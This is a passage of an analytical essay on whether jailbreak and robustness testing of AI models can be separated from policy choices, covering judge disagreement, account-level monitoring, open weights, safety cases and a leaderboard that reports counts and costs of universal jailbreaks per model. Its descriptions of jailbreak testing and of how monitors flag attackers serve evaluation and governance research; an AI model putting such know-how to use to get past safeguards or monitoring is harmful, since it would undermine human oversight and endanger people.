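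No sensible policy would count these 31 replies as harmful, so this discrepancy is mostly a measurement error and has little to do with values. Supporters of the integration view would overstate their case if they treated every disagreement between judges as a hidden policy choice. DeepInception is a less clear example, with a success rate of zero from one judge and 37.3% from another. People could reasonably disagree about whether dangerous advice spoken by a fictional character counts as harmful, and the judges may have applied different definitions. But one of them may also have handled stories badly. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, people would have to label the replies independently to tell these explanations apart.

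*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of responses. It found that the judges used different definitions of a successful jailbreak, and that one called JADES performed best overall. Such comparisons can help reduce the errors that judges make in applying a criterion, but they can't show that the human labelers used the right criterion.

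### Publishing results for many settings

A defender of separation can reply that testers could publish results for many settings and let readers choose, as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do with probabilities. The maker of filter A could publish its 2% and 8% error rates without mentioning balanced accuracy. A games company and a hospital could then each work out break-even figures from their own traffic. A tester could also report success after one, ten and a hundred attempts, so that each company could look up the result for the limit it plans to impose.

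This reply deals with most of the difficulty in both invented examples, because none of the published numbers would depend on how bad a miss is or how many attempts a service should allow.

Researchers on image classifiers already have a method for this. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed plotting a model's error rate against the size of the change an attacker may make, as a step towards separating the analysis of robustness from the choice of a limit. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) show why the whole curve matters. They attacked models trained in several ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The table gives the share of pictures that three of the models got wrong when the attacker could shift each colour value by up to 1, 4 or 8 steps out of 255.

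| Largest change allowed | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margins for two distance measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 38% | 43% | 54% |
| 4 steps | 68% | 57% | 74% |
| 8 steps | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures as training examples, gave the best result for the smallest change and the worst, by one point, for the largest. All three limits are within the range researchers commonly use. A team that wanted to promote adversarial training could report only the first row without misstating any number.

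Adding a few more limits would reduce this problem without removing it. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two separate sets of limits, it is possible to construct two classifiers so that the first performs better at every limit in one set and the second performs better at every limit in the other. Yet when they reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, they found that 12 reported results for a single limit and only five examined the full range.

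For language models, the equivalent of a full curve would include the responses, so that a reader who disagreed with the judge could score them again. Researchers often don't keep or release enough data for this. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite a review of 24 prominent language model benchmarks, of which only four came with scripts for replicating the results. Researchers could fix much of this by keeping and releasing more data. Some records will have to stay private, however, because a complete set of successful responses about poisons would be dangerous, and somebody would need to decide who may see it.

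### What publication leaves undecided

Even with a complete curve, readers have to decide which part of it matters. Risse and colleagues accept that people still need some way to judge whether a change is large or small, especially where two models' curves cross. Testers can fairly leave this choice to whoever uses the results, but they have to make other choices themselves, before there are any results to publish.

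One policy choice is which attacks to try. A robustness curve uses one way of measuring the size of a change, and Risse and colleagues found that rankings could differ when they used another. A curve for small changes to pixels does not cover a pirate who evades a copyright filter by adding a large background to footage of a boxing match. Running more kinds of attack would help, but Carlini and colleagues advise adapting attacks to each defence, so there is no complete list. Testers have to decide where to search hardest, which depends partly on which attackers they consider most dangerous.

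The definition of harm also limits what readers can do with published results. A reader with a stricter view of political lobbying can rescore the saved responses, but rescoring can't show how the system handles requests the testers never sent, such as requests about stalking or requests in a language they left out.

Testers have to make these choices because testing everything would cost too much. The experiment on Llama 2's settings generated 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings, or 240,100 responses for a single model. At one minute per response, a person would need about 4,000 hours to judge them all, or roughly two years of full-time work. Automatic judges are much cheaper but make the errors described above. Repeating the experiment for ten kinds of harm in five languages would multiply the total by fifty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large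 Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes a way to predict the success rate after many attempts from a smaller number of attempts. This could save a great deal of money if the prediction holds for the system being tested, but it can't predict the results of attacks or harms that nobody has sampled.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, describe choices like these as "hidden governance decisions". They mean decisions about whose safety matters and which languages and social groups a test should cover. They object that AI companies present evaluations they designed themselves as if these had the legitimacy of technical standards, which usually come from long negotiations between experts and affected groups. Their essay is about rhetoric and authority and doesn't test whether a more representative group would design different evaluations. In some cases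 it might not. For example, almost everyone would want a chatbot to refuse to help with nerve agents, and the hard questions there are mostly technical.

After reviewing about 110 publications, Eriksson and colleagues conclude more broadly that no benchmark is neutral. They selected publications mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, which support that conclusion, as expected. The examples of the two filters and the lobbying requests are better evidence because anyone can check how the result changes with the choice. They also show that some scores involve more policy than others. Choosing between the filters requires a view about how harmful misses are compared with wrongful blocks, but measuring the four error rates does not.

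A hospital could make the choices that remain after publication. It could tell the testers which harms it fears, which languages its patients speak and how many attempts it will allow, and leave the design of the attacks to them. Otherwise the testers will have to decide, and they may well reuse requests that are already available. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, took their 50 requests from a selection that earlier researchers had made from AdvBench, a public collection. That was reasonable for studying how scores behave, but nobody had chosen those requests with a hospital's patients in mind.

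## Whether testing a model alone says enough about safety

Even if a hospital made these choices itself, the resulting attack success rate would measure only the model and any filters around it. Supporters of the integration view argue that this rate isn't enough to judge safety, because harm also depends on users, other software, monitoring and the institutions that respond when something goes wrong.

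### Requests that look the same

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for harm. Their argument is mainly about misuse and runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on what somebody does with it.
2. People who plan to misuse an output can leave the plan out of their request.
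3. The model then receives the same request from them as from honest users, so it can only help both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both often costs too much.
5. Defences against misuse must therefore lie mostly outside the model, and a test of the model alone usually can't establish that it is safe.

Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm comes from the webpage behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. Marketing departments ask for very similar emails. If the requests are identical, a filter that blocks 90% of the phishing emails also blocks 90% of the matching marketing emails, however skilled its engineers are. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses avoid this problem because they can check the link.

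Monitoring also helps, because a company that hosts its own model can look at everything an account has asked. Suppose a warning sign appears in 20% of an attacker's requests and 5% of everyone else's. Blocking each request with the sign would stop only a fifth of the attacker's requests and annoy many honest users. If the company instead flags any account with at least 12 such requests in 100, it will catch about 99% of attackers and flag about 0.4% of honest users, assuming the requests are independent. If one account in a thousand belonged to an attacker, that would still mean about four honest users flagged for every attacker, so someone would have to review the flagged accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of detection far easier than building safety into the model, although they acknowledged in 2024 that developers had published too little to show how well it worked.

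Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for harmful requests that look the same as harmless ones, but how many do is an empirical question. They apply it to biological weapons because the information is easy to find online, the hard part is the laboratory work, and most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology. Each question may look ordinary by itself, but a long series could reveal the attacker's purpose. New models can also differ from earlier ones in how much they help with the laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, because they want red teaming to give early warning of new capabilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack. Such a test examines little besides the model and its tools.

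Narayanan and Kapoor also accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to produce them. They first listed intimate images of adults made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They agreed and corrected the essay, adding that refusing all nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off for many developers. So a safeguard in the model can make sense even when the model lacks the relevant context, if refusing honest requests does little harm.

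### What O'Keefe disputes

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agreed with many of their points but objected to the general claim. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the wider system or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place takes skill, and he considers blanket statements against either kind of intervention unhelpful.

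Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that specialists don't even agree on which research belongs to the field. If calling a model safe means that releasing it will lead to little harm, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can establish this from the model alone. But O'Keefe is right if it means that changing the model can reduce harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support him.

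A simple formula separates the two claims. The expected number of harmful incidents is

N × s × h,

where N is the number of attacks, s is the share that get what they want from the model, and h is the share of those that go on to cause harm. A model test estimates s. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against one company's model, but a scanner stops 99% of the resulting messages. Another company's model gives way to only 2% of attacks, but nothing stops the messages afterwards. With equal numbers of attacks, the second company has ten times as many harmful incidents, although its model is ten times as resistant. Yet either company could reduce its incidents by improving its model, provided that attackers didn't respond by trying more often.

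Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with O'Keefe about how much to rely on defences outside the model. They say that defences against misuse must be primarily outside models, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. Neither side measures how much harm each kind of defence prevents. O'Keefe's position is less likely to be wrong but offers less guidance. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule works well for phishing, but would work badly for child abuse images if they had not made an exception.

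### What outsiders could reach in 2023

Two studies from 2023 give some evidence about how much a system's surroundings matter. They mostly cover specialised systems rather than general chatbots, so they are better evidence about machine learning at that time than about machine learning today.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders could see or change in a system each respondent worked on, and compared the answers with what researchers assume when studying six kinds of attack.

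All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had more access than is realistic. Many attacks on classifiers require the attacker to examine the model's internal parameters and choose its inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents reported a system that allowed outsiders to do both, while 34.6% reported one open to attacks that don't require access to the model's internals. Studies of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, mostly assumed control of 10–30% of that data. Few respondents drew a share in that range from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it.

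Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries, or trial inputs, that outsiders could send with the number that eleven published attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Published attacks needing this many | Respondents whose system allowed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
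| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few systems had a limit in that range. But about 24% of respondents had a system that allowed enough queries, since an attack that needs 1,000 also works under a higher limit. The mismatch is therefore smaller than it looks in the table.

Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on query limits in a security assessment, because a company can easily change them. They also found no significant relationship between how much respondents knew about security and how much access their systems gave outsiders. Some of these systems may have been hard to attack only because the business had no reason to give outsiders access, and they could become easier to attack if the company launched a public version.

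The survey relied on what respondents knew about their own systems, so it could have missed ways into them. Most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and recruiters excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A survey of companies that build on general language models could give very different results.

### A tax fraud and the measure that would have stopped it

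*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* examines eight documented cases, most of them from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. It argues that many attacks don't justify building a more robust model, because they are unlikely or because a measure outside machine learning would work better. In one case, researchers got past a company's spam filter, but the other parts of the company's detection system still worked.

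The tax fraud is the only one of the eight cases for which the review reports a financial loss. A Chinese government office used facial recognition to check the identity of people submitting invoices. Criminals impersonated other people with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million.

A recogniser that resisted small changes to pixels would probably not have helped. The faces belonged to the people whose identities the criminals had stolen, so the recogniser could match every face correctly and still let the fraud through. The office's mistake was to treat a matching face as proof that the person was there. A test of the recogniser's accuracy under attack could have missed this mistake, although a test of the whole identity check might have found it.

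The review suggests registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, a secret number that a device uses to sign invoices. The office can check the signature without learning the key, and the key cannot be worked out from a photograph of its owner. The criminals would have needed to steal a key from each victim or fool the official handling registration. This would have blocked the method they used, though people could still have submitted false invoices in their own names.

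Eight cases are too few to show that outside measures remove most of the risk in general, and the review judges its remedies by reasoning, without trying them. Its cost calculation also depends heavily on how much damage an attack does. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, q the share of inputs that come from attackers, and r the number of times worse an error under attack is than an ordinary error. If every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model does as well under attack as it does otherwise, the robust model is worth using when it lowers accuracy by less than

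rqA / (1 − q + rq).

If a company's model is 95% accurate and one input in a thousand is an attack, the company should give up at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy for robustness when all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack is 100 times worse, the company can give up to 8.6 points. The review acknowledges that the harm can differ this much, and it still recommends robust models for some governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

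### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers in older industries already assess products in the settings where they will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety. They use "upstream safety" to mean assessing a general model apart from any particular use. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Passing the factory's tests would therefore be little evidence that the same robot is safe in a care home.

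Downstream analysts start with a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and work back to the technical faults and human mistakes that could cause it. Upstream assessors start with what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, and rely on capability tests and red teaming. McDermid and colleagues point out that engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while jailbreaks have succeeded in tests at rates in the tens of percent. They don't conclude that the models are unacceptable, because whether they are depends on how people use them. Other safeguards may stop a dangerous reply from doing harm.

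Adding safeguards helps much less if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose 20% of attacks get past a model, and each of two further filters misses 1% of what reaches it. If their failures are independent, one attack in 50,000 gets past all three. If instead the filters share a weakness that makes both miss the same tenth of the attacks that beat the model, at least one attack in 50 succeeds, which is 1,000 times as many. Engineers call this a common cause failure. McDermid and colleagues consider it a particular danger when one AI model guards another and both were trained on the same data. Testing each part separately would not reveal the problem, because each filter could still appear to miss only a small share of attacks.

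McDermid and colleagues suggest keeping upstream tests to identify the general ways a model fails, and having people who know the setting work out what each failure would mean there. If a driving system performs badly on unfamiliar data, for example, engineers moving it from France to Germany should check whether road signs have the same meanings and sizes in both countries. They sketch a joint safety case, in which evidence about the general model supports claims about a particular system. This is still a research proposal, and they acknowledge that general models change too quickly for engineers to do the analysis by hand.

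An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that making each component less hazardous may not reduce harm. It compares AI with Hurricane Katrina. The authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood control after the storm, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. This is a reason to look beyond individual components, but not to stop testing them. The essay's point about chatbots is more useful to testers. Long conversations can weaken a model's safety training, and people use chatbots in ways that developers didn't expect. Car makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even when the contract forbids it, and testers could similarly include the conversations that people actually have with chatbots.

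### When anyone can download the model

Open weights make it harder to rely on controls outside the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. No company then limits their attempts or reviews their account, and they can remove any separate filter.

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, so a low attack success rate for the published version is weak evidence of safety. It is more informative to test how much the model can help an attacker after someone has removed its safeguards. This is a test of the model alone, and its result matters more than it would for a hosted service, because the developer can't recall copies of the weights.

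One of the eight cases in the review of documented attacks raised a similar problem before large language models became common. Cylance sold an antivirus program to home users, so attackers could study it on their own computers. The review concluded that robust machine learning was one of the few workable defences, which makes this case the clearest exception to its general advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that some outside defences don't depend on who hosts the model. An email scanner works equally well on a phishing message written by a private copy. They would judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. With a large group of collaborators, they rated the marginal risk of open models low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but substantial for creating intimate images without consent.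 They made these ratings by early 2024, and the one for vulnerabilities in particular could change as models improve.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 10% over the one before, each increase looks modest, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. A limit on marginal risk therefore needs a fixed baseline, or each model that stays just under the limit will raise the level of risk allowed for the next.

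Outside defences also work much better against some harms than others. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks, including cyber threats, if it lets anyone publish any open model. This is slightly overstated, since repairing vulnerable software reduces the danger from both open and closed models. But he is right that rules for closed services leave a large gap if attackers can download an equally capable model.

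### When nobody knows the future uses

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a question about safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context. The developer of a general model can't list every context in advance. McDermid and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem from their work on an electric motor for vehicles, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model. A car might have one motor for each wheel, a single motor on the rear axle or some other arrangement, and analysing all the possibilities was harder than analysing one actual design.

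The developer can still test for dangers that vary little between uses, such as help making nerve agents, and state the conditions under which the results hold. A company that builds a medical service on the model can then test that service for its own patients and staff. But many people use a general chatbot directly, including for medical advice, with no company in between to assess that use.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on the most advanced AI cover large developers as organisations, instead of particular models or uses. Those developers would then have duties even when nobody can predict how their models will be used. A hospital would still need another way to judge whether a model was good enough for its wards.

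Assessing a model only once its uses are known could also be too late. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* criticises the assumption that AI is dangerous mainly after deployment. A faulty brake line hurts nobody until someone drives the car, but a sufficiently capable model could do damage while its developers were still training or testing it. They would have to assess it before it had any customers. Even then, its surroundings would matter, including the computers it could reach, the people watching it and their authority to shut it down.

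## Separate work joined by an agreed decision rule

The linked view draws on both sides of this dispute. Testers can measure a model or a filter on its own, as supporters of separation want. But the people who will act on the result must first decide which harm matters and how much of it they will tolerate, and identify what protection exists outside the model. For example, a bank's risk committee can set a limit on fraud without knowing how jailbreaks work, and testers can then use that limit instead of judging for themselves how much fraud is acceptable.

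The best argument for this arrangement is that a company has to choose its threshold before it sees the test results. A company that has spent heavily on a chatbot and then learns that 7% of attacks succeed can easily persuade itself that anything below 10% is fine. If it had committed to 5% beforehand, it would have to delay the release or openly break its own rule. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they collect data for much the same reason.

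### Settling the decision before the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the decision and the people who will make it.
2. State the harm they want to prevent and how often they will tolerate it.
3. Derive a test target, which is the highest attack success rate compatible with that limit, given the expected number of attacks and the safeguards outside the model.
4. Run the test without changing the target.
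5. Act as agreed, by releasing the system, delaying it or adding protection, and repeat the test when the system changes.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe a similar route from decision to threshold. They discuss tests of dangerous capabilities, but much of their advice also suits robustness tests. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. She cares only about the coming year and her own jurisdiction, so if it has no nuclear plants, testers can ignore attacks on them. She is also worried only about insiders, who can already program and know the network, so she would learn little from testing either skill. Gekker and colleagues conclude that the test should examine whether the system can help someone move between computers inside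 the network without setting off standard security software, a question that a tester who began with a list of available hacking exercises might have missed.

Gekker and colleagues, who worked at the AI security company Pattern Labs, want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure, closely tied to the feared harm, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result exceeds it. They advise experts to argue about the threshold while designing the test, because disputes after the results arrive do far more damage. An attack success rate is easy to compare with a threshold but harder to tie to harm, since it depends on the number of attempts and on who judges the replies. Gekker and colleagues base their advice on earlier work in the field and leave experimental validation to future research, so there is little direct evidence that organisations following such a procedure make better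 decisions.

Technical AI governance covers some of the work needed to get from a policy goal to a test. Reuel and colleagues define the field as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. It can identify where officials need to intervene, inform their choice between options and give them better ways to enforce a rule. Digital watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, are an example of why this work is needed. Policymakers took up the idea although it was unclear whether existing methods could achieve what they wanted.

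Several of the field's problems correspond to steps in the procedure. Turning "little fraud" into a number engineers can test is part of what Reuel and colleagues call operationalization. Outside testers also need access to the system, and a buyer needs to verify that the company released the same model it tested. Research that makes a model more robust falls outside the field unless it supports governance. Reuel and colleagues also warn against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values, and say solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance.

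### From five frauds to a test target

In an invented example, a bank plans to offer a chatbot that can look up accounts and start payments. Its risk committee expects 1,000 determined attempts a year to steal from customers through the chatbot. It will tolerate at most five successes, and will compensate the victims. The bank's payment monitoring stops 90% of the attempts that get past the model.

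In the earlier formula for harmful incidents, N × s × h, N is now the number of attempts, s the share that get past the model and h the share of those that monitoring misses. If the committee will tolerate L successes, the bank stays within its limit when

s ≤ L / (N × h).

With these figures, s can be at most 5 / (1,000 × 0.1), or 5%. Fifty attempts would get past the model, monitoring would stop 45 of them, and five would succeed. If monitoring stopped only 50%, the model could let through no more than 1%. Ten would then get past the model, and monitoring would stop five.

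A model that lets through 3% of attempts is therefore good enough with the better monitoring but not with the worse. The bank can also use the calculation to see its options after a bad result. If the model lets through 7%, the bank can improve the model or raise the share that monitoring stops to about 93%.

The same reasoning supports a recommendation in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. GovAI wants developers to report whether their safeguards are adequate for each major way they offer a model, because different customers may get the same model with different safeguards. It observes that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't cover access controls or monitoring after release. If a tester measures only s, the bank has to guess h.

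### What the calculation assumes

An attempt in this example is everything one fraudster does before succeeding or giving up. If each fraudster can send 50 independent prompts, the success rate per prompt must be no more than about 0.1% to keep the rate per fraudster within 5%. A 3% success rate in a test that sent each request once would therefore not be reassuring.

The 90% figure has to apply to the attempts that get past the model. Fraudsters who can fool the model may also be better at evading the monitoring, so a figure based on ordinary fraud could be too optimistic. The calculation also assumes that all successes do equal harm and that the number of attempts stays at 1,000 even if criminals hear the chatbot is easy to fool.

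The attacks in the test also have to resemble those the bank will face. NIST, the American standards institute, stresses that evaluations must keep changing because attackers change their methods, so the bank can't treat one year's result as permanent.

"At most five" is ambiguous too. If successes average five a year and occur independently, the bank will have more than five in about 38% of years. To stay within five in 19 years out of 20, it would need an average of about 2.6, so the target would fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

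The committee must also decide who bears the risk of an unlucky test. Suppose it wants a model with a true attack success rate of 5% to have at most a 5% chance of passing. In a test of 300 attacks, it could accept no more than eight successes. But a model with a true rate of 3% would fail this test more than half the time, even though it is well within the limit. In a test of 1,000 attacks that met the same requirement, that model would fail only about 6% of the time. The testers can calculate these probabilities, but the committee must choose between paying for a larger test, risking a bad model and rejecting a good one.

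### Assurance cases

The bank's decision now depends on a chain of claims. Engineers can set out these claims, with the evidence for each, in an assurance case, which is called a safety case when it concerns safety. The bank's main claim would be that fraudsters succeed at most five times a year. Call centre records might support the estimate of 1,000 attempts, an attack test might support the 5% figure, and staged frauds might support the 90% figure. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can see which claim to challenge.

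In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) sketch one assurance case for a language model that handles code and another for one that handles ordinary language. They divide the safeguards into five layers, running from controls on user access to checks on what people or programs do with the output. A further layer covers the people and tools that review incidents and update the other safeguards.

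Their cases assume that some attacks will succeed, because nobody can list every input in advance and repeated use gives attackers more chances. A case's strength therefore depends on how well the system deals with successful attacks. Each case includes counterclaims, which assurance engineers call defeaters. For example, the case for code claims that when the model translates a program into another programming language, tests will catch any change in what the program does. A counterclaim is that an attacker could find unusual situations that the safeguards don't fully cover. The developer has to answer the counterclaim or revise the case.

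The two cases are illustrations, and Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues don't report using them to approve or reject a real product. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on making the results of safeguard tests useful for decisions. It offers an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

Safety cases have been used outside AI since 1965, beginning in the British nuclear industry. AI researchers often cite this history as a reason to use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the history is relevant only if the methods carry over to AI, and that much of the AI work departs from them.

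Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. In established safety engineering, a case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly, for example, rests on careful engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on tests without a crash. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published case for offering evidence that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining why that evidence is enough. They fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what a developer already wants to do.

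They acknowledge that the AI researchers' test methods are rigorous and that more recent work discusses earlier stages of development. They don't show that the traditional approach would have prevented any particular AI failure. But their criticism exposes a weakness in the bank's plan, which is only to check whether the finished chatbot is good enough. If the committee had been involved earlier, it could have asked whether the chatbot needed to start payments at all. Limiting it to payees the customer has already approved might prevent more fraud than a better filter.

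Feakins and colleagues also object to turning the arguments in safety cases into hard standards, because standards are static and a safety case should change as people learn more. This seems to conflict with the linked view, which requires a fixed threshold. The bank can meet both demands by revising the threshold at set intervals or after a serious incident, but never between seeing a test result and acting on it.

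### A leaderboard with its own standard

In July 2026, the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which combines a robustness test with a norm for judging the results, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent a set of common jailbreaks, in any known or easily discovered version, from reliably producing usable help.

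FAR.AI wrote the standard itself and didn't derive it from a tolerable number of attacks. Timm and colleagues think that how robust a model needs to be is a complex question, and that a full answer would require detailed risk modelling. They found a minimum much easier to define, reasoning that a developer should at least use publicly described defences that several competitors already have in their products.

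They tested each model with 1,500 combinations of known techniques, 1,000 chosen at random by a computer and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The full test had 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas. To save money, they first tried each combination on a few requests and dropped the combinations that did badly. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

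| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates the Grok 4.5 result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested. According to the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that meets the 75% mark in at least one area, and none of the expert's combinations met it in biology.

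Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the models. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judges with human labels on 600 replies, the judges missed about 24% of real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of failures as successes. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the replies were accurate or would help an attacker.

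The zero results call for more caution, because finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with up to about 0.3% of all combinations working. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI stresses that failing the standard shows that a model lacks defences already in use elsewhere, but meeting it doesn't show that the model is secure.

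Basing the standard on existing practice means that nobody has to know how many terrorists will try to use a chatbot, and a developer can't easily claim that the standard is impossible to meet. But this approach compares developers with each other rather than with a limit on harm, so if every company had poor safeguards, the minimum would be low. The standard also gives no reason to think that a cost of $14,000 would deter someone who wants to make a nerve agent.

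The leaderboard therefore provides part of what the linked view requires. It specifies the attacks, the harms and the threshold for failure, but it doesn't name anyone who has agreed to act on the result. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems. If a government did this, the proposed norm would become a decision rule.

### Who chooses the numbers

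One objection to the linked view is that people disagree about what is tolerable. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles and found that many came with little guidance on which results should prompt a change. Most of these measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, but robustness scores have the same problem. The bank can compare the cost of fraud with the value of the chatbot, but no such comparison will persuade everyone when the harm is mass poisoning.

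The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that thresholds for what a model can do are easier to measure than thresholds for risk. Gekker and colleagues also prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Such thresholds make the result easier to agree on, but someone still has to decide which capability makes the risk unacceptable.

Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI has no established way to form a scientific consensus on policy. He wants the NeurIPS conference to learn from the UN's climate panel, whose scientists reach agreement through discussion and record their dissent when they can't. Such a process could help establish how often attacks succeed and how reliable the tests are, but it would be much less suited to deciding how many frauds are acceptable.

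A supporter of the linked view can reply that people have to make these decisions anyway, and will make them less carefully without a rule. In a recent example, some people feared that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model when it was released to the public. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that American officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally. An agreed threshold might not have ended the argument, but everyone would have known what evidence could settle it.

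The number of attempts is often unknown as well. The bank can estimate it from earlier fraud, but nobody has comparable records of people trying to make nerve agents with a chatbot. If the bank's estimate ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 attempts, its target would range from 5% down to 1%, and it would be prudent to use 1%.

For rare catastrophes, even a good estimate of how often attacks succeed may not help much. Suppose ten people a year try to make a weapon, monitoring stops 90% of those who get past the model, and society will tolerate one success in a thousand years. The model must then let through no more than 0.1% of attempts. To be 95% confident of this, testers would need to run about 3,000 attacks without a success, each as persistent as a real one. In such cases, the calculation mainly shows that an attack test can't justify the release by itself. Developers would need other evidence,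 or could keep the dangerous capability out of the product.

The objection about power is harder to answer. If the bank assumes 500 attempts a year instead of 1,000, its permitted success rate doubles. The same happens if it claims that monitoring stops 95% of the attempts that get past the model instead of 90%. An independent tester could then measure the success rate accurately and report that the chatbot had passed, although the bank had decided the outcome through its assumptions.

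FAR.AI's standard raises a milder version of this concern. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention that FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, also tests models for developers before release. This work gives FAR.AI relevant expertise but is also a reason to involve others in setting the standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies about STREAM, their standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. STREAM covers what developers disclose, including how results inform their decisions, and that is probably easier to agree on than how much risk to accept.

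Publishing the assumptions before the test would let outsiders challenge them, and comparing them with later incidents would show which were wrong. If the bank recorded 600 attempts in the first three months, it would have to lower its target. But the customers who could lose money have no seat on the risk committee, and they can do little with the published figures if the committee can ignore them. A law could move the choice from the bank to a regulator or a standards body, whose members would then have the same power over the result.

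## What happened when EU law required robustness
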